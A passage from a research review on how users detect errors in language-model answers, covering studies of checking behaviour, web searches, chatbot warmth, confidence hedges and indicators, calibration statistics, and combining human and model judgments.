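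For a user who relies on a model whenever its chance of being right seems better than even, GPT-4 matched expectations best of the eight models, with a score of 0.569. It ranked last for a user who demands 99 percent certainty. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. But the models' scores at the 99 percent threshold ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, so the ranking there is weak evidence that GPT-4 is worse than the others.

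At 99 percent, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, and a score of 0.38 means people would have given the model roughly a 60 percent chance of answering them correctly. This was true of both weak and strong models. In one case, Llama 2 correctly calculated how consumers divide extra income between spending and saving, which made people more confident that it could do a simple sum, but it got the sum wrong.

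*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports a more general version of this mistake. People expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated, and still expected this after seeing evidence that the abilities weren't.

However, errors on easy tasks don't always discourage people from using an AI tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

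Average bids for the tool fell from 27 cents after one failure to 21 cents after five. They were 23 cents when the failures were on simple diagrams and 25 cents when they were on complex ones, but this difference wasn't statistically reliable. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind a tool that fails in ways a human wouldn't if they can see the pattern. But the uncertainty around the estimated difference extends to about 3 cents, which is as much as two extra failures lowered bids, so the experiment can't rule out a meaningful effect of difficulty.

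These predictions seem to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' second survey, in which people rejected no more answers to hard questions than to easy ones. But Dreyfuss and Raux's participants made their predictions without seeing an answer. Perhaps people doubt the model on a hard question until they read a plausible answer. Researchers could test this by asking the same people, before and after they see the model's answer, how likely it is to be right.

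### Hard questions with answers that are easy to check

A question can be very hard to answer even though its answer is easy to check. The anagram "elmtweoascnednkg" has a difficulty score of 97, but anyone given the solution "acknowledgements" can check it by comparing the letters. The obvious way to check a sum is to redo it, so checking gets harder as the sum gets longer. This is probably why the safe range was wider for anagrams than for sums.

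Answers to geography questions are easier to refute than to confirm. If a model names the largest city less than 27 km from Toronto, a reader can refute the answer by naming a larger one within that distance. To confirm it, they would need to know the size and distance of every other candidate. Being unable to think of a larger city is very little evidence that the answer is correct, unless the reader knows the area well.

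The difficulty of checking may therefore predict unnoticed errors better than the difficulty of answering. In the earlier example, the newer model made 15 errors on hard questions. Suppose users can check 8 of those answers as well as they check answers to easy questions. They would notice 6 of the 8 errors, and the share of all errors that go unnoticed would fall from 68 to about 45 percent, lower than with the older model.

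That improvement depends on users doing the check. The programmers who judged ChatGPT's answers to forum questions could look things up, yet they still missed many of the errors. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of anagrams with other tasks can't isolate the effect of checking, because the tasks differ in many other ways. A better test would pair problems from one subject, such as mathematics, that people fail equally often but whose answers are not equally easy to check. An equation could serve as the easily checked problem, since a reader can substitute the proposed solution back into it.

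## Deciding to check an answer, and checking it

Looking something up can expose an error that a user would never have spotted in the text, but only if the user chooses to check that answer and then recognises the error. If users check 30 percent of a model's wrong answers and recognise the error in 60 percent of those, they catch 18 percent of the errors.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when:

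probability that the answer is wrong × loss avoided by finding out > cost of the check

If a check takes 2 minutes and using a wrong answer adds 8 minutes of work, checking saves time on average when the answer has more than a 25 percent chance of being wrong (2 ÷ 8). If a wrong answer would add an hour of work, the threshold falls to about 3 percent.

Ruth couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones and knew only that 20 of her 100 answers were wrong. To her, each answer had the same 20 percent chance of being wrong, so she should check all of them or none. If each missed error would waste 8 minutes, she should check none, because checking all 100 would take 200 minutes and save only 160. Users who can partly tell right answers from wrong ones do better by checking only the answers they doubt most. The table shows what 20 checks would achieve, assuming the same equal bell curves as the earlier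 comparison between users and model confidence.

| Basis for choosing 20 of the 100 answers | Wrong answers among them | Minutes saved | Net gain after 40 minutes of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 4.0 | 32 | −8 |
| User's judgment (AUC 0.59) | 5.5 | 44 | +4 |
| Model confidence (AUC 0.75) | 8.9 | 71 | +31 |
| Perfect discrimination | 20.0 | 160 | +120 |

A user with the discrimination typical of Experiment 1 would spend 14 or 15 of the 20 checks on correct answers and leave 14 or 15 errors unchecked, so checking would barely be worth the time.

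These figures assume that every check on a wrong answer exposes the error. If only 60 percent do, a check is worth the time only when the answer has at least a 42 percent chance of being wrong. The user's 20 checks would then add 13 minutes overall, and the 20 chosen by model confidence would save 3. The results would be worse if some checks led people to reject right answers.

Skipping a check can be the right decision even if the answer turns out to be wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by its strategy. In its example, a person is right 60 percent of the time and an AI is right 99.999 percent of the time. If the person is unsure and accepts the AI's answer, that is a good choice, even in the rare case where the AI is wrong. An experiment that counts every accepted error as a failure of judgment would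 misclassify this choice.

### Who checks, and which answers they check

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded what people do when they are free to check a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, each with the chatbot's answer already shown. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones, and the researchers randomly varied which questions had the wrong answers. Participants could message the chatbot, press a button that opened Google results for the question, or use any other source. A browser extension logged the pages they opened.

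The questions were difficult, and for each one the researchers used the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the Anopheles mosquito. Another asked which non-primates were the first to show that they recognised themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, though the better-known study is of Asian elephants.

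Most people either checked everything or checked nothing. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for some. But when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 gave answers that the researchers classed as checking under certain conditions. Some of these participants may have had conditions that all six questions met, or that none met.

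The odds that a participant opened a website were almost the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong, and the results were similar for other AI sources and for messages to the chatbot. These estimates are very uncertain because only people who sometimes checked could show a preference. For websites, the 95 percent interval runs from odds about two fifths lower for right answers than for wrong ones to about two thirds higher. The researchers had edited the right and wrong answers to have a similar structure, so participants had few clues in the text about which answers were wrong.

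Trust in chatbots was the best predictor of checking. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a trust questionnaire had 93 percent lower odds of opening an ordinary website and 69 percent lower odds of consulting another AI source. Their odds of sending the chatbot a message were 2.7 times as high, so if they investigated further, they tended to ask the chatbot they already trusted. People were also more likely to open websites when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. Neither the chatbot's warmth nor people's familiarity with the topic made a reliable difference.

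Yazan and colleagues conclude that existing attitudes drive the decision to check, but checking could also have lowered trust, because participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task. Those who had checked all six answers had probably found out that the chatbot was often wrong, while those who hadn't checked might still have thought it was doing well. Participants also rated how hard each question was for the chatbot after answering it, when a conflicting search result might already have changed their minds. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to measure trust before the task or change it experimentally.

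### How accurate people were, and what warmth changed

Despite this checking, the chatbot's answer strongly influenced participants' answers. The paper's statistical model implies that an average participant using the neutral chatbot on an average question would choose the right option about 70 percent of the time when the chatbot was right and 23 percent when it was wrong, compared with 25 percent from guessing among the four options. A separate model implies that such a participant would agree with a wrong answer about 35 percent of the time, so many participants must have rejected the chatbot's wrong answer but chosen another wrong one.

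People with more trust or more familiarity with the topic were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The pattern was reversed for people who thought the question was too hard for the chatbot. One would expect both patterns if these factors affect how readily people accept answers. Knowing terms such as "hallucination" and "token" looked more useful. People who knew more of them were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong and not reliably less accurate when it was right, although the overall benefit fell just short of statistical significance.

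The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a warm or a neutral chatbot, so the warmth result doesn't share the trust result's uncertainty about cause and effect. The warm chatbot gave the same information as the neutral one, but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and closed by offering to explore the topic further. Participants agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers significantly more often, and Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth "subconsciously" encourages people to rely on AI when it is wrong.

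The effect was nearly as large when the chatbot was right. The estimates below are for an average participant and question.

| Chatbot | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.75 | 0.35 | 1.06 | −0.15 |
| Warm | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.98 | −0.56 |

The chatbot's warmth seems to have made people more willing to agree with it without much changing how well they told right answers from wrong ones. The paper treats the two cases differently because the p-value was 0.030 for wrong answers and 0.057 for right ones, but this is not evidence that the effects differ. Across all answers analysed together, the effect of warmth on agreement wasn't significant (p = 0.077), so even the greater willingness to agree needs confirmation. There is also no direct evidence that the influence was subconscious. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when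 explaining their decisions, but people often leave things out of a short written answer.

### Another AI or a web search

People who consulted more AI sources, such as other chatbots or search engine summaries, gave more accurate answers, but opening more ordinary websites was not linked to higher accuracy. Yazan and colleagues suggest that other AI tools may be a good way to check a chatbot, because they can combine many sources with little effort.

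Their further analysis gives less support to that advice. People who opened more AI pages on average were more accurate, but a given person was no more accurate on questions where they opened more AI pages than usual. Perhaps people who consult several AI tools are also more careful or better at this kind of task. Consulting several tools could still help, though. If someone consulted one other chatbot on every question, the analysis couldn't detect the benefit within that person's answers, because there would be no questions without it to compare.

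The way the researchers made the questions also favoured AI sources over websites. They got the chatbot's answers by sampling GPT-4.1 repeatedly and report that chatbots usually get the man-eater question right, so a second system would often have given the right answer. It would help less with errors that several models share. Web searches were likely to turn up the wrong answer, because the researchers had picked it from misleading search results. Many participants said they looked for agreement between sources, but on these questions the first website they opened could easily contain the same mistake as the chatbot's answer.

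People were slightly more accurate on questions where they sent the chatbot more messages than they usually did. The chatbot could search the web during the conversation, so it may sometimes have corrected its first answer, but the researchers didn't analyse what it said.

With only six questions, one odd question can change the results. Participants did worst on the question about the year in which a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers counted 2009, for France, as correct, but acknowledge that 2000, for Estonia, is also defensible under a slightly different reading. Someone who checked carefully and chose Estonia would have been marked wrong. The sample may also be unusual, since most people who started the survey left when they learned they would have to install the browser extension.

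### When an AI answer takes the place of a search

Everyone in that experiment saw a chatbot's answer, so it can't show how people would have searched without one. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. One group of 114 saw no AI answers. Another group of 104 also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in 2023.

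| | With AI answers | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Based the final answer on their own internet search | 19.1% | 92.9% |
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 58.4% |
| Gave the right answer | 63.9% | 74.2% |
| Time per question | 2.13 minutes | 1.57 minutes |

People with the AI answers searched far less on their own, and were slower and less accurate. These percentages are estimates from statistical models, which can differ a good deal from raw averages, but that doesn't explain such a large difference in searching.

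The rates of agreement and accuracy together suggest that people with the AI agreed with about 95 percent of its right answers and 67 percent of its wrong ones. People without it gave the same right answers about 83 percent of the time and the same wrong answers about 34 percent of the time. The AI's answers therefore led to a few more right answers and many more wrong ones.

If those rates stayed the same, people would do better with the AI answers than without them once the AI was right more than about 73 percent of the time. Current systems may well exceed that on questions like these. But a search could have caught many of the errors, as the results for people who saw no AI answer show.

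People's reports of their own checking can also be misleading. Across the three groups that saw AI answers, participants said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64 to 72 percent of questions, but they clicked on a link for only 31 to 35 percent. Some had apparently read only the titles. One wrote that they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title gave the same answer.

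### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

People would check answers more often if checking took less effort. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it helps them verify the answer. In their example, an AI says whether there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, the user would have to solve the maze to check. If the AI draws the route, the user can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall.

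A valid route in the model's explanation proves that there is a way through the maze. If the route crosses a wall, the user knows the explanation is wrong but still has to solve the maze to find out whether another route exists.

Many explanations describe how an AI reached its answer without making the answer easier to check. If an AI says a film review is positive and highlights the words of praise, the reader still has to read the rest to see whether the reviewer changed their mind. Highlighting is more useful when the AI says Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so, because the reader can confirm the answer without reading further.

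To support their argument, Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tasks from earlier experiments, looking for cases in which people working with an AI did better than either did alone. This happened in all five tasks where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. It also happened in three of the other 24, but in those three the result was the same when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence score.

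The pattern is striking, but the authors already knew the experiments' results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. A stronger test would have other people classify the explanations without seeing the results. Most of the 24 tasks also used older AI systems that showed which features had influenced a prediction, such as a defendant's age. For tasks like predicting reoffending, no explanation could establish the answer in advance, so the task itself may explain the failures as well as the type of explanation does.

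Their standard is also stricter than requiring people to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI is right only 10 percent of the time, but its explanations let people recognise every right answer. Someone who is right 80 percent of the time alone would reach 82 percent with this AI, and someone who is right 50 percent of the time alone would reach 55 percent. Both detect every error, but they still have to answer the other 90 percent of the questions themselves.

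### Searches that strengthen a false belief

Even when people decide to check an incorrect answer, checking can make them more likely to believe it. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, asked Americans to judge popular news articles, some of which professional fact-checkers had rated false or misleading. In all five experiments, people who searched online were more likely to believe the false articles. The increase was between 6 and 7 percentage points in the first four experiments and 11 in the fifth.

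In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false or misleading, 17.6 percent changed their verdict to true. Only 5.8 percent of those who had believed it changed their verdict to false or misleading.

Poor search results seem to be part of the reason. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded people's Google results. People were more likely to believe false articles than the group that didn't search if at least a tenth of their links came from unreliable news sites, but not if they saw only very reliable ones. People who pasted in the article's headline or web address got at least one unreliable site 77 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for other searches. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included that phrase often led to unreliable sites, while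 searches for "famine" without "engineered" never did. But the researchers didn't assign people to different results, so those who saw poor ones may have differed in other ways, such as digital skills.

Searching often increased belief in true articles too. In the two experiments that compared searchers with a separate group, belief in true articles rose by 7 and 15 points, more than belief in false ones. Those searchers may just have become more willing to believe what they read. In the three experiments where people judged the same article twice, belief in true articles rose by 2 to 5 points, less than belief in false ones, which suggests that searching made people worse at telling true articles from false ones.

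Searching can make people trust misleading content less. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after an internet search than before it. They rated only misleading videos, so we can't tell whether the search helped them distinguish misleading videos from accurate ones or made them more doubtful of everything. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) reports that people who had search results were more confident in their ratings of accurate language model answers than people who had none.

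News articles differ from chatbot answers, but a user who pastes a chatbot's sentence into a search engine may run into the same problem as someone who pastes in a headline. Searching for the original question, without the chatbot's answer or its distinctive phrases, is probably safer. That won't help when ordinary sources contain the same error. Yazan and colleagues asked which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia, but a participant who doubted the chatbot's answer of Venezuela and checked Wikipedia could have found a list that ranked Venezuela above Colombia.

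## Showing users the model's confidence

A developer could show users how confident the model is to help them decide which answers to check. Opening a reply with "I am not sure" will probably lower a reader's trust in the answer. But this helps readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones only if such replies are wrong more often than others and readers adjust their trust accordingly.

### Hedges matched to the model's confidence

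In Experiment 2, Steyvers and colleagues had each model explain its answers in nine ways, combining three phrases ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with the three lengths described earlier. They assigned the versions to participants without regard to model confidence, so an answer the model was almost certain of could begin with "I am not sure".

To estimate the effect of hedges that match the model's confidence, the researchers wrote a rule with two thresholds. For GPT-3.5, the matching hedge was "not sure" at a model confidence of 0.65 or less, "somewhat sure" above 0.65 and up to 0.75, and "sure" above 0.75. They then kept only the ratings where the participant had happened to see the matching hedge. Because the three hedges were shown about equally often, this leaves roughly 13 of each person's 40 ratings.

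| Answers from | User AUC, ordinary explanations | User AUC, matched hedges | Remaining discrimination gap | User ECE, ordinary explanations | User ECE, matched hedges | Remaining calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.589 | 0.694 | 0.057 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.046 |
| PaLM2 | 0.602 | 0.652 | 0.094 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.071 |
| GPT-4o | 0.592 | 0.689 | 0.092 | 0.165 | 0.111 | −0.030 |

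Both gaps narrowed for every model, and on GPT-4o's trivia answers users were better calibrated than the model's own confidence. But the matching was simulated, so no participant used a model whose hedges consistently followed its confidence. People who did might learn to rely on the hedges more, or they might soon stop noticing them.

For each model, the researchers also chose the thresholds that gave the best results on the same ratings, so the improvement looks somewhat larger than a developer should expect. For GPT-3.5, the average AUC over all the thresholds they tried was 0.649, still well above the 0.589 for ordinary explanations. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure, supports the main result. The same selection method gave AUCs of 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM2.

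As explained earlier, the matched hedges didn't make participants' final answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, because they seldom knew a better one.

### What is lost between the model and the user

If a model's internal confidence has an AUC of 0.75, it misses many errors, including most of those the model makes every time. Some of the remaining information is lost when the developer groups the scores into a few levels and expresses each level in words or numbers, and when the reader interprets them and judges whether the answer is correct.

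The loss from the thresholds is easy to calculate with the two equal bell curves used earlier. If the developer places the thresholds about half a standard deviation either side of the midpoint between the curves, users will see the three hedges in these proportions:

| Hedge | Share of right answers | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I am sure" | 49% | 16% |
| "I am somewhat sure" | 35% | 35% |
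| "I am not sure" | 16% | 49% |

A reader who ranks answers by these hedges alone has an AUC of 0.72. If the hedges had only two levels, split by one threshold in the middle, the AUC would be 0.68. Readers of GPT-3.5's matched hedges reached 0.694, so they may have used most of the information in the hedges.

Expressing a model's confidence in words can change the content of its reply. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that colliding carts have the same velocity. When Steyvers and colleagues told it to explain briefly why it was not sure, it wrote that the velocities might differ and that the correct answer was D, linear momentum. The doubts in such a reply come from the instruction to sound unsure and may be unrelated to why the model gave its answer a low probability.

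Phrases that a developer might treat as synonyms can have quite different effects on whether users rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases in a simulated trivia task. The rate was 4 percent for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84 percent for "I'm pretty confident it's" and 92 percent for "I'm quite sure it's". All the percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, but the difference between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" is too large to be mostly chance.

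In the last step, the reader accepts or rejects each answer. If the reader in the example accepts "somewhat sure" answers and rejects only the "not sure" ones, they accept 84 percent of the right answers and 51 percent of the wrong ones. Used this way, the hedges have an AUC of 0.66, down from the model's original 0.75.

### Indicators in a chatbot's interface

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of displaying confidence inside or outside the reply. In June 2025, 5,151 American adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly each looked at one screenshot of a question and a chatbot's answer. The question was how to care for a snake plant, how fast a 2 kg block accelerates under a force of 4 newtons, or what dose of labetalol to take for high blood pressure.

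Some participants saw a correct answer and others saw an incorrect one. The errors in the incorrect answers were advising daily watering for the plant, multiplying the force by the mass instead of dividing, and giving a starting dose five times too high.

Four designs showed either high or low confidence:

- a label under the reply
- the same message in a more prominent chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85 or 30
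- icons for sources, with a sentence in the reply such as "Plant experts agree" or a suggestion to double-check

Of two further groups, one saw source icons alone and the other saw no indicator. Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5, along with their trust in the chatbot. They then learned whether the answer was correct and rated their trust again.

The roughly 4,100 people who saw a confidence indicator rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.77 on average and incorrect answers at 3.62. By coincidence, answers shown with high confidence also averaged 3.77, and those shown with low confidence 3.62. People responded only slightly to the indicator and still rated low-confidence answers above the middle of the scale.

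No design made people reliably better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The difference between their ratings of correct and incorrect answers didn't vary significantly with the design or the level of confidence shown. The researchers showed high confidence as often on wrong answers as on right ones, so the indicator's AUC was 0.5, and it could have helped only by making people read more carefully.

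Even a perfect indicator would have helped readers only a little, because they barely responded to the confidence it showed. If it had shown high confidence on every correct answer and low confidence on every incorrect one, the two differences of 0.15 would have added up to about 0.30 points. Given how much the ratings varied, this would have raised the AUC from about 0.55 to an estimated 0.59. (These AUCs compare single ratings from different people, so they aren't directly comparable with those in Experiment 1.)

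The task may partly explain the small response. Participants judged a single screenshot, had nothing to gain from being right and didn't have to act on the answer. The low-confidence wording was also odd in places. On the block problem, it included a warning that "there may be disagreement in the math world" about a formula from school physics.

Once people learned whether the answer was correct, its correctness affected their trust far more than the confidence indicator did. On the five-point scale, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points after correct answers and fell by 1.42 after incorrect ones. It fell more when the chatbot had shown high confidence in the incorrect answer. Warren and colleagues don't give averages for each combination of confidence and correctness in their text, but their test statistics imply a fall of about 1.5 points after errors shown with high confidence and 1.3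 after errors shown with low confidence, if the groups were about equal in size.

They conclude that developers may do better to err towards low confidence, because confident errors reduce trust more than hedged correct answers do. But any error lowers trust and any correct answer raises it, so that comparison mostly shows the effect of being wrong. The difference between confident and unconfident errors is a better measure of the effect of confidence, though part of it may be users losing the extra trust that the high-confidence message had created a minute earlier.

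### When lower trust is useful

Hedges had more effect in Kim and colleagues' 2024 medical experiment with 404 people. Besides the groups described earlier, who saw plain AI answers or none, 186 participants saw answers with hedges. First-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but...") made people rely less on the AI's wrong answers and answer more accurately. Impersonal hedges were less effective.

People's agreement with the AI's wrong answers must have fallen more than their agreement with its right ones. Half of the AI's answers were wrong and every question was yes-or-no, so a general loss of trust that reduced agreement with both equally would not have changed people's accuracy.

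The hedges may have raised accuracy without showing people which answers were wrong, though. Participants could search the web, and those who saw no AI answers had done better than those who saw unhedged ones. Hedges that led people to search for themselves would therefore have raised accuracy even if the hedges were unrelated to the AI's errors. If the AI had been right 95 percent of the time, the same hedges might have lowered accuracy by sending people to a less accurate source.

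The cost of hedging a correct answer is easier to see in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, who also varied the tone of the AI's responses, both to factual claims, on which it was always right, and to opinions. On a scale from 0 to 100, people's beliefs moved towards the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points after a hedged response, 15.6 after a neutral one and 13.2 after an emphatic one. They moved away from the AI's position in 22.7 percent of trials with hedges and 17.6 percent with a neutral tone. (For the emphatic tone, the paper's text gives 45.1 percent, but its own counts imply about 17.5.)

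These averages combine facts and opinions, so they don't isolate the effect on factual questions. They still suggest that hedging a right answer makes people less likely to benefit from it, and that sounding certain has little advantage over a neutral tone.

### What an indicator with an AUC of 0.75 can achieve

A user who relies only on a confidence indicator can't separate correct answers from incorrect ones any better than the indicator does. When several answers carry the same label, the user has no way to tell which are right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* cites an earlier experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust into line with the system's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions.

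Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and its confidence indicator has an AUC of 0.75. If the developer sets a single threshold that labels 20 percent of the right answers "low confidence", the same threshold labels 54 percent of the wrong ones, according to the earlier calculation with equal bell curves.

| Label | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
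| High confidence | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| Low confidence | 16 | 11 | 59% |

A user who rejects every low-confidence answer catches 11 of the 20 errors. That is nearly twice as many as the typical user in Experiment 1 would catch alone if they rejected the same number of right answers.

The improvement doesn't extend to the nine wrong answers labelled "high confidence". A user who goes entirely by the label catches none of them, but would have caught about three without the label if their own judgment were unrelated to it. These errors also have the model's highest confidence ratings, so asking it again would seldom expose them.

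Even low-confidence answers are more likely to be right than wrong, so a user who can only accept or reject answers would judge 80 correctly by accepting them all and 75 by following the label. The label is more useful for deciding which answers to check. Low-confidence answers are wrong 41 percent of the time and high-confidence ones 12 percent, so a user who checks answers when the chance of error exceeds 25 percent, as in the earlier example, would check only the low-confidence ones.

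With a more accurate model, the same indicator would raise more false alarms for every error it caught. If 95 of the 100 answers were right, about 22 would be labeled low-confidence, and only 3 of those would be wrong. Users who checked a few and found no errors might start to ignore the label, even though it distinguished right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

### Numbers, words or marked claims

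Numbers can show more levels of confidence than a few hedging phrases can, and they let users set their own thresholds. Someone can act on an answer with 70 percent confidence when choosing a film but would never accept it for a drug dose. With hedging phrases, the developer sets the threshold for "not sure" for every user and purpose.

A confidence score is useful only if it is accurate and users know what it measures. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth found that the calibration error of GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence on school mathematics fell from 0.75 to 0.04 after they trained it. Showing users the model's scores from before that training would have misled almost all of them.

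Users can misinterpret a confidence score even when it is accurate. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, aged 16 to 29. Most preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, but the users disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that". A user who believed this would check least when the confidence score was high, even if the answer was wrong.

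Words are more familiar and can be part of the reply. Their meaning varies between phrases, as the trivia experiment showed, but a developer can limit this by always using the same few phrases. Either form would reach people who wouldn't think to ask how confident the model is. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American users, asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common ways of checking an answer.

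A single confidence score for a whole reply, in either form, is of little use when the reply contains many claims. Suppose two replies each make ten independent claims. In the first, nine claims each have a 99 percent chance of being right and one has a 60 percent chance. In the second, each claim has a 94 percent chance. The chance that every claim is right is about the same, 55 percent for the first reply and 54 percent for the second. A reader of the first reply needs to check only the 60 percent claim, but the score doesn't show which one it is. A reader of the second has no obvious claim to check first.

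A recent test found that marking individual claims, which should solve this problem, had some unwelcome effects. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from gpt-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw either a bar showing uncertainty for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each argument for or against its main claim, or the answer's text with uncertain words shaded red. Participants could search the web and open links.

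Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often. The bar and the diagram didn't, but they made people less confident in their own answers. The diagram also led people to check outside sources less, perhaps because inspecting the model's scores felt like checking. None of the three reliably improved accuracy.

The shading may have failed because it used token probabilities, which measure uncertainty about wording as well as facts. A confident mistake would have stayed unshaded among words shaded red, which could make it look safer than with no shading at all. The other two designs used scores that the model generated when prompted, so the designs differed in signal and display as well as level of detail. Villavicencio and colleagues also didn't select answers for which the uncertainty was informative, because they wanted to test the methods as developers currently use them.

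Warren and colleagues also cite experiments with more encouraging but mixed results. In one, highlighting phrases by how factual they were made answers easier to check. In another, highlighting the code that programmers were most likely to need to edit helped them finish sooner. In a third, marking the uncertain parts of a reply led people to accept fewer wrong answers but also to reject more right ones.

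## Combining human judgments with automated flags

A confidence indicator leaves users to weigh the model's score against their own impression of the answer. A fixed procedure can do this for them by rejecting every answer with a low score, passing those answers to a person, or merging separate judgments from the person and the program.

We can compare these procedures on the earlier batch of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, from which a typical reader (AUC 0.59) and a program (AUC 0.75) each rejected 10 right ones. We assume that the reader's mistakes are unrelated to the program's and that the other two procedures also reject 10 right answers.

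| Procedure | Answers the reader judges | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Reader alone | 100 | 15 |
| Program alone | 0 | 27 |
| Program flags 67 answers, reader decides on those | 67 | 22 |
| Reader's and program's scores merged | 100 | 28 |

Having this reader review the program's flags is worse than using the program alone. The program flags about 42 wrong answers and 25 right ones, but the reader, judging from the text alone, accepts about 20 of the 42 wrong answers as correct. Combining the two scores with the best possible weights catches one more error than the program does, but requires someone to read 100 answers. The reader's review is worth the time only if the reader has other information, such as knowledge of the subject or search results.

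### When a weaker judge helps

Suppose the reader knows enough about the subject to reach an AUC of 0.70. That is still below the program's, but the reader can now add a good deal if the two make different mistakes. If the judges' separate d′ values are d₁ and d₂, the best weighted sum of their scores has:

combined d′ = √[(d₁² + d₂² − 2r × d₁ × d₂) ÷ (1 − r²)]

Here r is the correlation between the reader's and the program's scores, measured within the right answers or within the wrong ones. It is high if the wrong answers that convince the reader also get high confidence from the program. The program's d′ is 0.95 and the reader's is 0.74.

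| Correlation (r) | Combined AUC | Wrong answers caught, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 32 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 29 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 27 |
| Program alone | 0.75 | 27 |

The gain disappears when r equals the smaller d′ divided by the larger. That ratio is 0.78 for this reader and 0.34 for the reader with an AUC of 0.59.

The values 0.4 and 0.7 come from *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022), in which 145 people and five image-recognition programs named the objects in photographs blurred by noise. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a program, and about 0.7 between two people or two programs. A person and a program together could therefore beat two people or two programs, even when one partner was less accurate than the other, as long as the gap was fairly small. Readers may share more errors with a language model than with an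 image classifier, because a language model can learn their misconceptions.

An early experiment found a large benefit from pairing a language model with people who scored lower than the model on their own. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) studied whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. Participants answered MMLU questions by chatting with an assistant from Anthropic. People alone got 57.2 percent right and the model's best result was 65.6 percent, but people with the model got 75.4 percent. On questions about a long story that participants had five minutes to consult, people alone got 48.6 percent, the model's best result was 66.9 percent, and people with the model got 76.8 percent.

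These participants did much more than accept or reject a reply. They asked the model for single facts before asking about the question itself, and some put each option to it as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between. They also knew more than the lay people who score about 35 percent on MMLU questions. But only four participants remained per task after the researchers removed the best performer from each group for doing better than the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which doesn't happen in ordinary use. On the 84 MMLU questions where the group's pooled confidence reached its maximum of 99 percent, its answer was still wrong 19 percent of the time.

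### Merging confidence scores

If a person and a model each give a probability that an answer is correct, Bayes' rule shows how to merge the two. The odds of a probability p are p ÷ (1 − p), and:

combined odds = person's odds × model's odds ÷ prior odds

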